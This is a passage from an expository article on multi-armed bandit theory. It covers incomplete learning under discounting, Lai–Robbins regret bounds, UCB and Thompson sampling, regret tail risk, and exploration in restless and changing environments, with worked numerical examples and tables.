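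A seller can easily avoid this by always keeping its price far enough from the uninformative one that the two models' predictions differ by at least a fixed amount. Its beliefs then approach the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues found two modified versions of the one-customer-ahead policy whose expected shortfall against a seller who knows the true model never exceeds a constant, however many customers come.

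Learning can fail even when outcomes aren't random. In 1991 Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien analysed a seller whose demand is unknown but deterministic, so that charging a price once reveals the profit at that price. Loginova and Taylor report that the seller is still guaranteed to learn everything relevant only under strong conditions, such as a continuous and quasi-concave (single-peaked) profit function. With one smooth peak, the seller can compare nearby prices and move towards the peak at little cost. If profit might have a second, higher peak far away, small steps from the lower peak only reduce profit, and searching for the higher one means risking a substantial loss.

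In some bandit problems, an optimal agent always finds the best arm. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, suppose that every arm's expected reward is a linear function of a single unknown number. If that number affects every arm, each pull gives information about it. The agent then learns the number under any policy, so both an optimal agent and one that always picks the arm that currently looks best eventually choose only the best arm. In their pricing example, demand is a line with a known intercept and an unknown slope. The possible lines meet only at a price of zero, so every positive price is informative.

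This result fails if we add one arm whose reward doesn't depend on the unknown number. An agent that starts pulling that arm learns nothing more and stays there, which is why Mersereau and colleagues call it a retirement option. They assume that rewards and beliefs are normally distributed and that the retirement option is best for some range of the unknown number. They prove that an optimal agent then has a positive probability of retiring when another arm is better. The proof uses states in which the agent's estimate lies well inside the range where retirement is best and its remaining uncertainty is small. The agent reaches such a state with positive probability and retires there, because the expected benefit of another test is less than the reward it would give up, even though its estimate may still be wrong.

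An agent can learn about the alternatives without exploring if its preferred action keeps providing evidence about them. Otherwise, it has to give up some expected immediate reward to learn, and discounting limits how much it will give up.

### How general the result is

Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, extended the analysis to any finite number of arms, or an infinite sequence of them. They assume geometric discounting and independent arms, each of which belongs to one of finitely many types, such as "good" and "bad" above. They show that any arm an optimal agent chooses, even on the first pull, has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. In job search, one of the applications they mention, this means that a worker may take a job, learn how well it suits them and optimally stay until retirement without trying another.

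The theorem guarantees only that at least one type of the chosen arm can survive. In the worked example, the good type has a 15/16 chance of never being abandoned, and the bad type is always abandoned. Banks and Sundaram prove that better types have a better chance of surviving if a higher reward is always stronger evidence of a better type. Without that condition, a better type can have a worse chance. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.5 and a second arm is one of three types. With probability 0.50 it always pays 0, with probability 0.49 it always pays 0.6, and with probability 0.01 it is the best type, which pays 100 with a 1 in 100 chance on each pull and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tries the second arm once. It stays for ever if it gets 0.6 but leaves if it gets nothing, so the best type survives only if the first pull pays 100, a chance of 1 in 100.

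Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general bandit model in which the index rule is optimal. The problem arises because the data are "endogenous", meaning that the agent's own choices determine what data it gets. By 2009 Mersereau and colleagues were calling the result for independent arms the Incomplete Learning Theorem.

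Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, describe it as well known that, with independent arms and any discounting of the future, an optimal learner always has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm. This can fail when one pull reveals everything about an arm, such as one that pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, because an agent patient enough to try it can't be misled. The claim applies when rewards are noisy enough that a good arm can produce a bad run, as is the case in most problems of interest. The same failure to find the best option later appeared in AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined for all computable environments.

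### What patience changes

As the table shows, a more patient agent is less likely to abandon a good arm, but it loses more when it does. Losing 0.3 per round forever amounts to a discounted loss of 3 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 300 at 0.999, counted from the moment of quitting. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.19 and 0.29. The probability of the mistake falls about as fast as the loss grows, but it stays above zero at every discount factor below 1.

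In 1981 Frank Kelly worked out how the index rule behaves as the discount factor approaches 1. Jacko reports that, for arms that either succeed or fail and under a technical condition on the priors, the rule reduces to choosing the arm with the fewest failures so far, with ties going to the arm with the most successes. If every arm sometimes fails, an agent following this limiting rule always returns to each arm, because the others eventually accumulate more failures. The agent therefore pulls every arm infinitely often and identifies the best one with certainty, which Jacko calls complete learning.

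The rule earns poor rewards, however. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the better arm fails once every five pulls on average and the worse arm once every 1.25. To keep the failures equal, the agent must give the worse arm a fifth of all pulls forever, so its average reward is 0.68 instead of 0.8. Kelly noted that the rule is a slight variation on one that Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952, in which the agent stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure. Robbins had seen the same drawback, that an agent can learn which arm is better and still use the worse one at a regular rate.

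The effect is stronger in the example with a safe arm, where the odds needed to continue approach zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The limiting agent never takes the safe payment, because any chance that the risky arm is good, however small, could pay off over an unlimited future. If the arm is bad, the agent becomes increasingly certain of this but keeps pulling it, at a loss of 0.3 per round.

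For a discount factor just below 1, Kelly described three stages of behaviour. The agent first balances failures across the arms, which Kelly called information gathering, then departs from that rule more and more, and finally always pulls the same arm. A more patient agent learns for longer, but any agent that discounts at all still reaches the last stage. An agent avoids that stage only by following the limiting rule, under which it never makes full use of what it has learned.

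The final stage is also less firmly tied to optimality than these theorems may suggest. Easley and Kiefer (1989) prove in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that, for any chosen margin, some policy within that margin of the optimum learns every parameter the data can reveal. Other policies within the same margin behave very differently in the long run. In the worked example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 follows the optimal policy for 100 rounds, then switches to any rule that keeps testing both arms forever. Rewards after round 100 have a combined weight of about 0.00027, and the two policies can differ by at most 0.3 per round, so the switch lowers the total reward of about 6 by less than 0.0001. By the agent's own measure, exploring forever after round 100 and never exploring again are almost equally good, so a very slight departure from optimality could produce either.

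## Logarithmic regret: exploration that thins out but never ends, 1985–2026

A discounting agent doesn't need to explore forever, though it loses almost nothing by doing so if it starts late enough. An agent that counts every round equally must explore forever to do well whatever the arms' true success rates are. Herbert Robbins gave a rule for doing this in 1952. With two arms, the rule pulls the one with the higher average reward so far, except on two endless lists of rounds fixed in advance, one reserved for each arm. If the lists grow sparse enough, the forced rounds' share of the total shrinks toward zero, and the average reward per round approaches that of the better arm. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a biographical memoir, notes that this rule became the prototype for a class of rules in control engineering.

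Robbins's rule does not specify how sparse the lists should be. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, pointed out that the best spacing depends on the unknown success rates. They worked out the least exploration that any good rule must do and built a rule that explores no more than that in the long run.

### The least exploration that is enough

Their answer depends on how quickly data can tell two success rates apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. For an arm that succeeds with probability $p$, compared with a hypothetical arm that succeeds with probability $q$, it is

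$$d(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Each logarithm compares how likely an outcome is under $p$ and under $q$, and the formula averages the logarithms over the real arm's outcomes. If the real rate is 0.5 and the hypothetical one is 0.6, a success counts as −0.182 and a failure as +0.223, so the average is 0.0204 per pull. The evidence for the true rate typically doubles about every 34 pulls. The divergence is zero only when the rates are equal, and it isn't symmetric, since $d(0.6, 0.5)$ is 0.0201.

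The theorem applies to the uniformly efficient rules defined earlier, whose regret grows slowly on every bandit in the class. This excludes a rule that always pulls the first arm, which has no regret when that arm is best and enormous regret otherwise. Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times a uniformly efficient rule pulls an inferior arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. If that arm's mean is $\mu_a$ and the best arm's is $\mu^*$, then

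$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the right-hand side is 49, so the rule must try the worse arm about $49 \ln T$ times. The table gives the same calculation for an easier and a harder pair.

| Success rates | Divergence | Pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds | In a billion | In a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
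| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.511 | 27 | 41 | 54 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.0204 | 677 | 1,015 | 1,354 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.00020 | 69,000 | 104,000 | 138,000 |

Total regret grows without limit, but very slowly. With two arms that succeed at rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the worse arm is pulled at a rate of about $49/t$ at round $t$, or about once in 20,000 rounds near the millionth round and once in 20 billion near the trillionth. Each of these pulls loses 0.1 successes on average, so about 68 successes are lost in the first million rounds and only another 34 in the next 999 million.

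The proof compares the real world with a hypothetical one in which the worse arm is the best. Suppose that arm's true rate is 0.5, and the rule pulls it $n$ times in $T$ rounds. In the hypothetical world its rate is just above 0.6, but with probability roughly $e^{-0.0204n}$ its results still look like those of a 0.5 arm. The rule would then behave as it did before and neglect the best arm for nearly all $T$ rounds, so its expected regret in the hypothetical world is at least of order $T e^{-0.0204n}$. To keep this from growing like a power of $T$, the rule must let $n$ grow like $\ln T / 0.0204$. After 677 pulls, the probability of such misleading results is about one in a million, which is small enough for a million rounds but not for a billion, so the rule must eventually pull the arm again.

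The bound applies only in the long run. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that a strategy can have less regret at a particular time than the formula gives, contrary to a common belief. For rates of 0.5 and 0.51, the formula would give 46,000 pulls of the worse arm in the first 10,000 rounds. At the start, before any rule can tell the arms apart, regret grows in proportion to time. They also quote a bound for any fixed number of rounds $T$. With $K$ success-or-failure arms, every strategy has a regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ on some bandit. The hardest bandit changes with $T$, because arms that are too close to separate in a thousand rounds may be easy to separate in a million.

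### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also gave a rule that achieves their bound. Among the arms it has pulled at least a certain fraction of the time, the rule treats the one with the highest average as the leader. The other arms take turns as challengers. The rule computes an upper confidence bound for each challenger, which is the highest mean still reasonably compatible with that arm's results. It pulls the challenger if this bound is at least the leader's average, and otherwise pulls the leader.

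Later versions drop the leader and simply pull the arm with the highest upper bound. The best-known family, UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives an arm with average reward $\hat\mu_a$ and $N_a$ pulls the index

$$U_a(t) = \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{2N_a}}$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds arm A has succeeded in 540 of 900 pulls and arm B in 50 of 100. A's index is 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66 and B's is 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69, so the rule pulls B. If B goes on succeeding half the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 30 more pulls the rule returns to A.

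B's index then starts to rise again, because $\ln t$ keeps growing while $N_B$ stays the same. Under UCB, every neglected arm therefore eventually has the highest index again, and the agent plays it. An arm's Gittins index stays fixed while the agent plays another arm, so an agent that follows Gittins indices can abandon an arm for good. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms, their UCB indices are equal when B has had about $50 \ln t$ pulls, very close to the minimum of $49 \ln t$.

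The square-root bonus is wasteful when success rates are near 0 or 1. For rates of 0.9 and 0.99, it leads to about $62 \ln T$ pulls of the worse arm, although the minimum is $6.9 \ln T$. A refinement called kl-UCB replaces the bonus with the divergence. Its index for arm $a$ is the largest rate $q$ for which $N_a\, d(\hat\mu_a, q)$ is at most about $\ln t$. Kaufmann and Garivier report that kl-UCB matches the Lai–Robbins bound, including the constant, on every bandit with success-or-failure arms.

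### Thompson sampling

The oldest bandit algorithm, which Thompson proposed in 1933, explores through random draws. It keeps a posterior for each arm's success rate. In each round it draws one value from each posterior, pulls the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's posterior with the result. It therefore pulls each arm with a probability equal to the current probability that the arm is the best.

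In the earlier example, the doctor's standard treatment cures half of patients and the new one has cured one of eight. The probability that the new treatment is better is 10/512, so Thompson sampling gives it to the next patient with that probability, about 1 in 51. Results from the standard treatment don't change this figure, so the doctor is certain to try the new treatment again eventually, after an average wait of 51 patients. Another failure would lower the probability to about 1 in 93 and lengthen the next wait. A Bayes-optimal doctor with the same posterior and a discount factor of 0.99 never tries the new treatment again.

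Thompson sampling uses a prior but is not Bayes-optimal. It chooses arms according to the probability that each is best, ignoring the value of learning more and, in particular, how many patients are still to be treated.

Kaufmann's *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) analyses Bayes-UCB, a related rule without the random draws. In its simplest form, the rule ranks arms at round $t$ by the value that each arm's success rate has a $1/t$ probability of exceeding. In the doctor's case, this value passes 0.5 for the new treatment once $1/t$ falls below 10/512, so the rule returns to it just after round 51. Kaufmann proves that a slightly modified version matches the Lai–Robbins bound for any prior that gives positive density to every possible mean. For Thompson sampling, researchers had proved this only for particular priors.

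### Bayes-optimal play without discounting

The optimal agents in the earlier examples stopped exploring so soon because of discounting, not Bayesian reasoning. An agent can also be Bayes-optimal for a fixed number of rounds $T$ that all count equally. In 1987, Lai showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that a class of upper-confidence-bound rules is asymptotically optimal both for each bandit separately and on average over a prior. In Kaufmann's account of the second result, the lowest achievable average regret grows like $C (\ln T)^2$, where $C$ depends on the prior.

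The logarithm is squared because the two arms can be nearly tied. On a bandit with a gap of $\Delta$ between two arms, the regret is roughly proportional to $(\ln T)/\Delta$, which is large when the gap is small. A smooth prior gives some probability to gaps of every size, and averaging over them contributes another factor of $\ln T$. For two success-or-failure arms with uniform priors, Kaufmann's formula gives $C = 1/6$, so the leading term is about 32 lost successes in a million rounds. A rule with a fixed chance of settling on the wrong arm, however long the game, would do far worse, with average regret proportional to $T$. The Bayes-optimal agent's chance of settling on the wrong arm must therefore shrink as its horizon grows.

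Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved a similar result for a version of the Gittins index with a deadline. The index is the same break-even price as before, except that the agent has only $m$ rounds left. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, it exceeds the posterior mean by roughly

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{m}{(\ln m)^{3/2}}\right)}$$

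when $m$ is large, where $\sigma^2$ is the posterior variance of the arm's mean. This bonus disappears as the deadline approaches, while UCB's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing.

Lattimore also gives a two-round example in which the deadline makes the index rule and the Bayes-optimal rule disagree. Arm 1 has a posterior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and arm 2 has a mean of $\nu$ and variance of 1/2. Their indices are 0.195 and $\nu + 0.113$, so the index rule starts with arm 2 whenever $\nu$ is above 0.0825. The Bayes-optimal rule does so only when $\nu$ is above 0.1165. If $\nu$ is 0.1, the expected total reward is 0.335 when starting with arm 1 and 0.318 when starting with arm 2. The agent has more to learn from arm 1 because it is more uncertain, but it can use what it learns only if it tries arm 1 in the first round. Each arm's index leaves out the expected reward lost by postponing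 the other arm.

The disagreement is small enough that both rules perform well. Lattimore proves that the finite-horizon index rule has regret of order $\ln T$ on every bandit with normally distributed rewards, and that the fully Bayes-optimal rule does too when there are two arms. A badly chosen prior eventually stops mattering as the horizon grows, though it can add a lot of regret over shorter horizons. These guarantees apply to a series of agents, each planning for a longer game than the last, and each agent stops exploring as its deadline nears. Lattimore adds that a guarantee that holds at all times is unlikely to exist if the agent's uncertainty about the deadline leads to geometric discounting.

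A succession of short-sighted agents does not explore as a far-sighted one would. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies agents who arrive one after another, such as shoppers reading earlier reviews, and each make a fixed number of choices. Each agent sees the whole history and plays Bayes-optimally for its own rounds, with a small penalty for each pull and the option to skip. The agents explore a little for their own benefit. Yet for any fixed number of choices per agent, there is a positive probability that they collectively give up on the better arm, and their average regret grows in proportion to time.

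### When exploration can stop without loss

The Lai–Robbins argument depends on a possible world that fits the data from the agent's favourite arm but in which another arm is better. If the agent can rule out every such world, it doesn't need to keep testing the other arms, and its total regret can stay below a fixed limit.

An agent that knows the best arm's success rate can keep its total regret finite, and *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) gives a rule for doing so. If the agent knows that the best arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it can tell that a favourite settling at 50 per cent isn't the best, and it has no reason to leave one that settles at 60. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, prove a tighter bound for an agent that also knows a minimum gap between the best arm and the rest. They also prove that knowing only the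 gap isn't enough to keep regret finite. An agent that knows two arms differ by 0.1, and whose favourite succeeds half the time, can't tell from the favourite alone whether the other arm's rate is 0.4 or 0.6.

Known relationships between arms can have the same effect, because pulling one arm then gives evidence about others. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) points out that several rules designed to be optimal for such problems can't take advantage of this. They include forced sampling of other arms, so their regret keeps growing in cases where it could have stopped.

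When circumstances vary, an agent may get the evidence it needs without deliberately exploring. If each treatment is best for some patients, a doctor who always chooses correctly still sees every treatment in use. But Goldenshluger and Zeevi's *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* shows that regret grows logarithmically again when circumstances vary too little. In their example, patients come in two equally common types, and each treatment's effect is a linear function of a variable $X$ that is −1 for one type and +1 for the other. The table shows the average reward in two possible worlds.

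| | World 1, $X=-1$ | World 1, $X=+1$ | World 2, $X=-1$ | World 2, $X=+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | **0** | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Treatment B | −1 | **1** | **1** | 1 |

The best choice in each column is in bold. A doctor in world 1 who always chooses correctly gives A to the first type and B to the second, and sees average rewards of 0 and 1. The same choices would give the same averages in world 2, where both are wrong. The doctor can distinguish the worlds only by sometimes giving a patient the treatment that looks worse. If each treatment were best for patients with several different values of $X$, the doctor could learn both lines without deliberately choosing a treatment that looks worse.

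Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition under which an agent can do without deliberate exploration. Their greedy agent fits the available data as well as it can and pulls whichever arm is best under that fit. They assume that the agent knows a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The greedy agent succeeds, with at most logarithmic regret, if learning the exact mean of any inferior arm would be enough to reveal that the arm is inferior.

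Two arms whose success rates add up to a known 1.1 meet this condition. An agent that keeps pulling an arm with a rate of 0.5 learns that the other must have a rate of 0.6, and switches. The condition fails if the list contains a "decoy", a false reward function under which an inferior arm keeps its true mean but is the best arm. After one initial pull of each arm, the greedy agent has a positive probability of choosing that inferior arm forever. With unrelated arms that succeed at rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the agent gets stuck on the worse arm whenever that arm's first pull succeeds and the better arm's fails, which has a probability of 20 per cent.

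The condition also explains the earlier example with a safe arm that pays 0.5. When the risky arm is good, the world in which it is bad is a decoy, because in that world the safe arm is best and still pays 0.5. When the risky arm is bad, there is no decoy, since pulling it eventually reveals that it is bad. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are typical in most standard bandit problems. Greedy agents do better where circumstances vary widely from one choice to the next and rewards depend on them in a simple way. Where a greedy agent succeeds, so does any reasonable rule, because the problem doesn't require deliberate exploration.

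### The risk of a very bad run

A rule with low average regret can still, on rare occasions, have very large regret. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows this for rules that meet the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. For many kinds of continuous reward, including normally distributed ones, the probability that such a rule's regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$. In a game of a million rounds, the chance of losing a fixed fraction of the total available reward is therefore very roughly one in a million.

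The typical cause is early bad luck on the best arm. The rule then pulls that arm so rarely that correcting the mistake takes a very long time. About $\ln T$ poor results are enough to keep the arm out of use for most of the game, and the probability of such a run is a power of $1/T$. Overrating the worse arm for that long would require good luck lasting for a number of pulls proportional to $T$, which is far less likely.

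Success-or-failure arms are safer. Suppose kl-UCB faces arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and the better arm fails every time it is tried. After $n$ failures, the better arm's index stays below 0.5 until about round $2^n$, so 20 failures keep it from being tried again for about a million rounds. The probability of 20 failures in a row is $0.4^{20}$, or about 1 in 90 million. For these two arms, the probability of a regret above $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1.32}$, where the exponent is $\ln 0.4/\ln 0.5$. The exponent moves towards 1 as the arms' rates get closer, so success-or-failure arms with nearly equal rates are only slightly safer. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to much broader families of rewards, and they find the exact rate at which the risk declines for rewards with finitely many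 possible values.

More exploration makes very large regret less likely. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the amount of exploration by $1+b$ makes the probability of a regret above $x$ fall at least about as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling exploration thus changes the rate from $1/x$ to $1/x^2$, but it also roughly doubles the average regret. The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. If the best arm's rewards vary more than a rule tuned for normal distributions assumes, the rule's average regret can grow as a power of $T$ instead of a logarithm, and almost in proportion to $T$ when the mismatch is large.

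### Why stopping can still be optimal

These results are consistent with the theorems about optimal agents that stop exploring. In the Lai–Robbins argument, neglecting the best arm causes regret proportional to $T$, so the rule must keep reducing the probability of that mistake as $T$ grows. For a discounting agent, the same mistake loses at most the gap between the arms times $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the agent runs. Once the probability of a mistake is small compared with $1-\gamma$, the agent expects to lose more reward by checking further than it would gain.

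The number of tries before an agent gives up should therefore grow with the logarithm of its horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, just as UCB's grows with the logarithm of time. In the earlier example with the safe arm, the divergence between a bad arm, with a rate of 0.2, and a good arm, with a rate of 0.8, is 0.83, so each tenfold increase in the horizon should add $\ln 10/0.83$, or about 2.8, pulls of a bad arm. The average number of pulls does rise by 2.8 for each factor of ten, from 3.3 at a discount factor of 0.9 to 11.7 at 0.9999, where the horizon is a thousand times longer.

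The two kinds of agent thus explore at a similar pace until the remaining rounds carry almost no weight for the discounting agent. A doctor with a discount factor of 0.99 gives all patients after the thousandth, together, less than a hundredth of the weight of one patient today, while regret counts each of them in full. The doctor therefore also loses very little discounted reward by treating those later patients well. If the earlier agent that switches to endless testing after 100 rounds used UCB from then on instead, its regret would grow only logarithmically, and it would still lose only a negligible amount of discounted reward.

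## Changing worlds and worlds too large to learn, 1988–2026

In a fixed world with a short list of arms, exploration stops or becomes ever rarer. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) measures exploration in each round by the expected immediate reward the agent forgoes, and proves that if a discounting agent follows any optimal rule, this forgone reward has a finite sum over an endless future. These results assume that the arms never change, that the agent can try them all, and that it can remember and compute whatever it needs. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may have a reason to explore for longer.

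### Restless bandits

In 1988 Peter Whittle introduced the restless bandit, in which every arm moves between states at random whether or not the agent pulls it, though pulling may change the probabilities. A state can be a physical condition, such as the wear on a machine, or the agent's belief about an arm whose condition it can't see.

Whittle supposed that the agent must pull exactly $m$ of $n$ arms in each round, then relaxed this to $m$ on average. The relaxed problem splits into one small problem per arm, linked only by a subsidy the agent receives for each arm it leaves alone. An arm's Whittle index is the subsidy at which the agent is indifferent between pulling it and leaving it. If arms change only when pulled, this is the Gittins index.

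Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as $m$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio, the best policy under the strict rule comes to earn as much per arm as the best policy under the relaxed one. Whittle had conjectured that always pulling the $m$ arms with the highest indices would do equally well in this limit. Weber and Weiss proved this under a stability condition and found a counterexample without it. Niño-Mora notes that index policies often perform well in practice too.

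Unlike a Gittins index, the Whittle index of a neglected arm can rise as the agent's last observation of the arm goes out of date, which gives the agent a reason to try it again.

### How often to look again

A small example shows how much exploration this produces. A safe arm pays 0.6 every round. A risky arm pays 1 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, and between rounds it switches condition with probability $q$. If $q$ were zero, an agent that saw the risky arm pay 0 would never return to it. With switching, the probability that the arm is good $k$ rounds after a bad result is

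$$p_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-2q)^k\big).$$

For $q$ up to 1/2, this rises towards 1/2 but never exceeds it. The safe arm therefore always looks better on current beliefs, so returning to the risky arm is exploration.

Suppose the agent tests the risky arm in the $n$th round after a bad result and, if the arm is good, stays until it pays 0. A good spell then lasts $1/q$ rounds on average and gains 0.4 per round over the safe arm. Each cycle ends with one pull that pays nothing and so loses 0.6. The average gain per round over the safe arm is therefore

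$$\frac{0.4\,p_n/q - 0.6}{n + p_n/q}.$$

The table gives the best waiting time for an agent that counts all rounds equally.

| Chance of a switch per round | Rounds from a bad result to the next test | Share of rounds spent on tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55 | 0.9% | 0.789 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 3.0% | 0.765 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10% | 0.690 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14% | 0.644 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 15% | 0.609 |
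| 1/3 to 1/2 | never tests | 0 | 0.600 |

An agent that always knew the risky arm's condition would average 0.8. At any switching rate below one third, the share of tests settles permanently at a positive level. This level is higher when the arm switches faster, but it drops to zero when the rate reaches one third. At that rate, even a test at the best possible odds has a 1/2 chance of finding a good spell, which is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.6, which equals the 0.6 lost on the final pull.

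Discounting no longer has to end exploration. In this example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps retesting for ever if the chance of a switch is below about 31 per cent. Patience matters more when the safe arm is better. If the safe arm pays 0.9, the same agent retests only when the chance of a switch is below 0.6 per cent, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 retests when the chance is as high as 5 per cent. At that payoff, an agent with a discount factor below 8/9 never returns after a bad result, however slow the change.

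Rustichini and Wolinsky (1992), in *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run*, studied a seller whose demand varies. They found that a discounting seller departs from the policy of a fully informed seller for a non-negligible share of the time, even when the rate of change is negligible and there is plenty of time to learn between switches. The example with the safe arm at 0.6 suggests why. With a discount factor of 0.9 and very slow change, the agent retests the risky arm once the probability that it is good has climbed back to about 13 per cent. If switches happen once in a million rounds, that takes about 150,000 rounds. Slower change lengthens the wait in proportion, so however slow the change, the agent is on the safe arm while the risky one is good in about 4 per cent of all rounds. But the share of rounds it spends on tests falls towards zero as change slows.

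### Heavy and light experimentation

Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady's *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999) studies a monopolist who maximises discounted profit over an infinite horizon while facing an unknown demand curve that switches at random. The seller knows the switching probabilities but can't see the switches. The optimal policy falls into one of two regimes, depending on the discount rate and how often demand switches. In one, the seller experiments heavily and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, the seller experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually becomes trapped in a limited part of the range of possible actions. A slight change in the discount rate or the switching rate can make the optimal policy jump from moderate to heavy experimentation.

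Such a trap can arise with Harrison and colleagues' two demand curves, which cross at an uninformative price of 1. A seller who looks only one customer ahead charges less than 1 when they give the second curve a probability below 2/3, and more than 1 when that probability is higher. Suppose the true curve switches back and forth, with the same probability in each direction. When the seller's probability is just below 2/3, their price is almost uninformative, so no sale or refusal can raise the probability past 2/3, and the chance of a switch keeps moving it back towards 1/2. Once the probability is below 2/3, it stays there, and the seller charges less than 1 for ever, although the best price is 1.33 about half of the time. Keller and Rady's seller plans ahead, but in the moderate regime this doesn't prevent a trap.

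Because switching keeps renewing the seller's uncertainty, no amount of past experience makes further experiments worthless. Experimentation persists in both regimes, at different levels.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly*, consider two competing firms that learn more about demand when their prices are further apart. Both charge the price that short-sighted firms would charge when the information is worth little, and they move their prices apart to learn when it is worth more. These experiments are temporary, and are most likely when the market changes fairly often but not too often, as in the table above.

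### How much regret change adds

In a changing world, regret measures how far an agent falls short of one that always knows which arm is currently best. The logarithmic minimum no longer applies, because achieving it requires going longer and longer without trying an arm. If the agent tries an arm only once in 10,000 rounds and that arm becomes the best, thousands of rounds can pass before the agent finds out.

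Aurélien Garivier and Éric Moulines used this observation to derive a lower bound in 2008. Suppose an agent tests an apparently worse arm $N$ times in $T$ rounds. Some stretch of about $T/N$ rounds then contains hardly any tests. If the arm becomes the best at the start of that stretch, the agent is likely to miss the change and incur regret proportional to $T/N$. The tests add regret proportional to $N$. The sum of the two is smallest when $N$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, so worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even if the world changes only a few times. A rule with logarithmic regret in fixed worlds has regret of order $T/\ln T$ in some worlds that change.

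Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi considered gradual drift in 2014. They limited the total movement of the arms' average rewards to a budget $V$ and found that the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows like $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In the hardest case, the best arm changes after each block of $L$ steps and leads the others by only about $1/\sqrt{L}$. The agent can barely detect this lead before the block ends, so it loses about $\sqrt{L}$ per block. There are $T/L$ blocks, and each uses about $1/\sqrt{L}$ of the budget, so $L$ can be as short as about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. Multiplying the number of blocks by the loss per block then gives the formula.

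The table compares the rates. It leaves out constant factors, so the figures show only how quickly regret grows.

| How the world changes | Worst-case regret grows like | At a million rounds | Share of rounds spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $\ln T$ | 14 | Tends to zero |
| A fixed number of jumps | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | Tends to zero |
| A fixed total amount of drift | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Tends to zero |
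| At a constant rate for ever | $T$ | 1,000,000 | Can stay above zero |

In the two middle rows, change becomes rare or slight relative to the length of the game, so exploration can still become less frequent. Garivier and Moulines studied rules that forget old results, such as an upper-confidence-bound rule that counts only results from a recent window. With a window of 1,000 rounds, an arm that the agent hasn't tried for 1,000 rounds counts as new, so the agent must keep trying every arm at least once per window. If the number of jumps is fixed, the window can lengthen with the game, and these forced tests take up a smaller share of the rounds. Under constant change, the window can't lengthen without limit, because most of the data in it would be out of date.

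In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi study the same problem for a seller whose demand curve changes over time. They cap the sum of the squared changes in demand and find that a seller can do much better when demand changes in bursts than when it changes smoothly. This is because a sudden jump is easy to detect, even though it makes old data worthless, while gradual change can go unnoticed as losses build up. When demand changes smoothly, near-optimal sellers give old sales less weight or use only a moving window of recent sales, and when it changes in bursts, they repeatedly test for a jump. A seller in a changing market should gather more information in total than one in a fixed market, but will have less that is still relevant.

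### Change that teaches, and change that doesn't

In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) show that only some kinds of change in the world save an agent from incomplete learning. Their agent never explores deliberately. After each observation it estimates an unknown number, then takes the action that would be best if the estimate were exact. In a fixed world, its estimates can converge with positive probability to a wrong value at which its action reveals nothing more about the number, as at the crossing price above.

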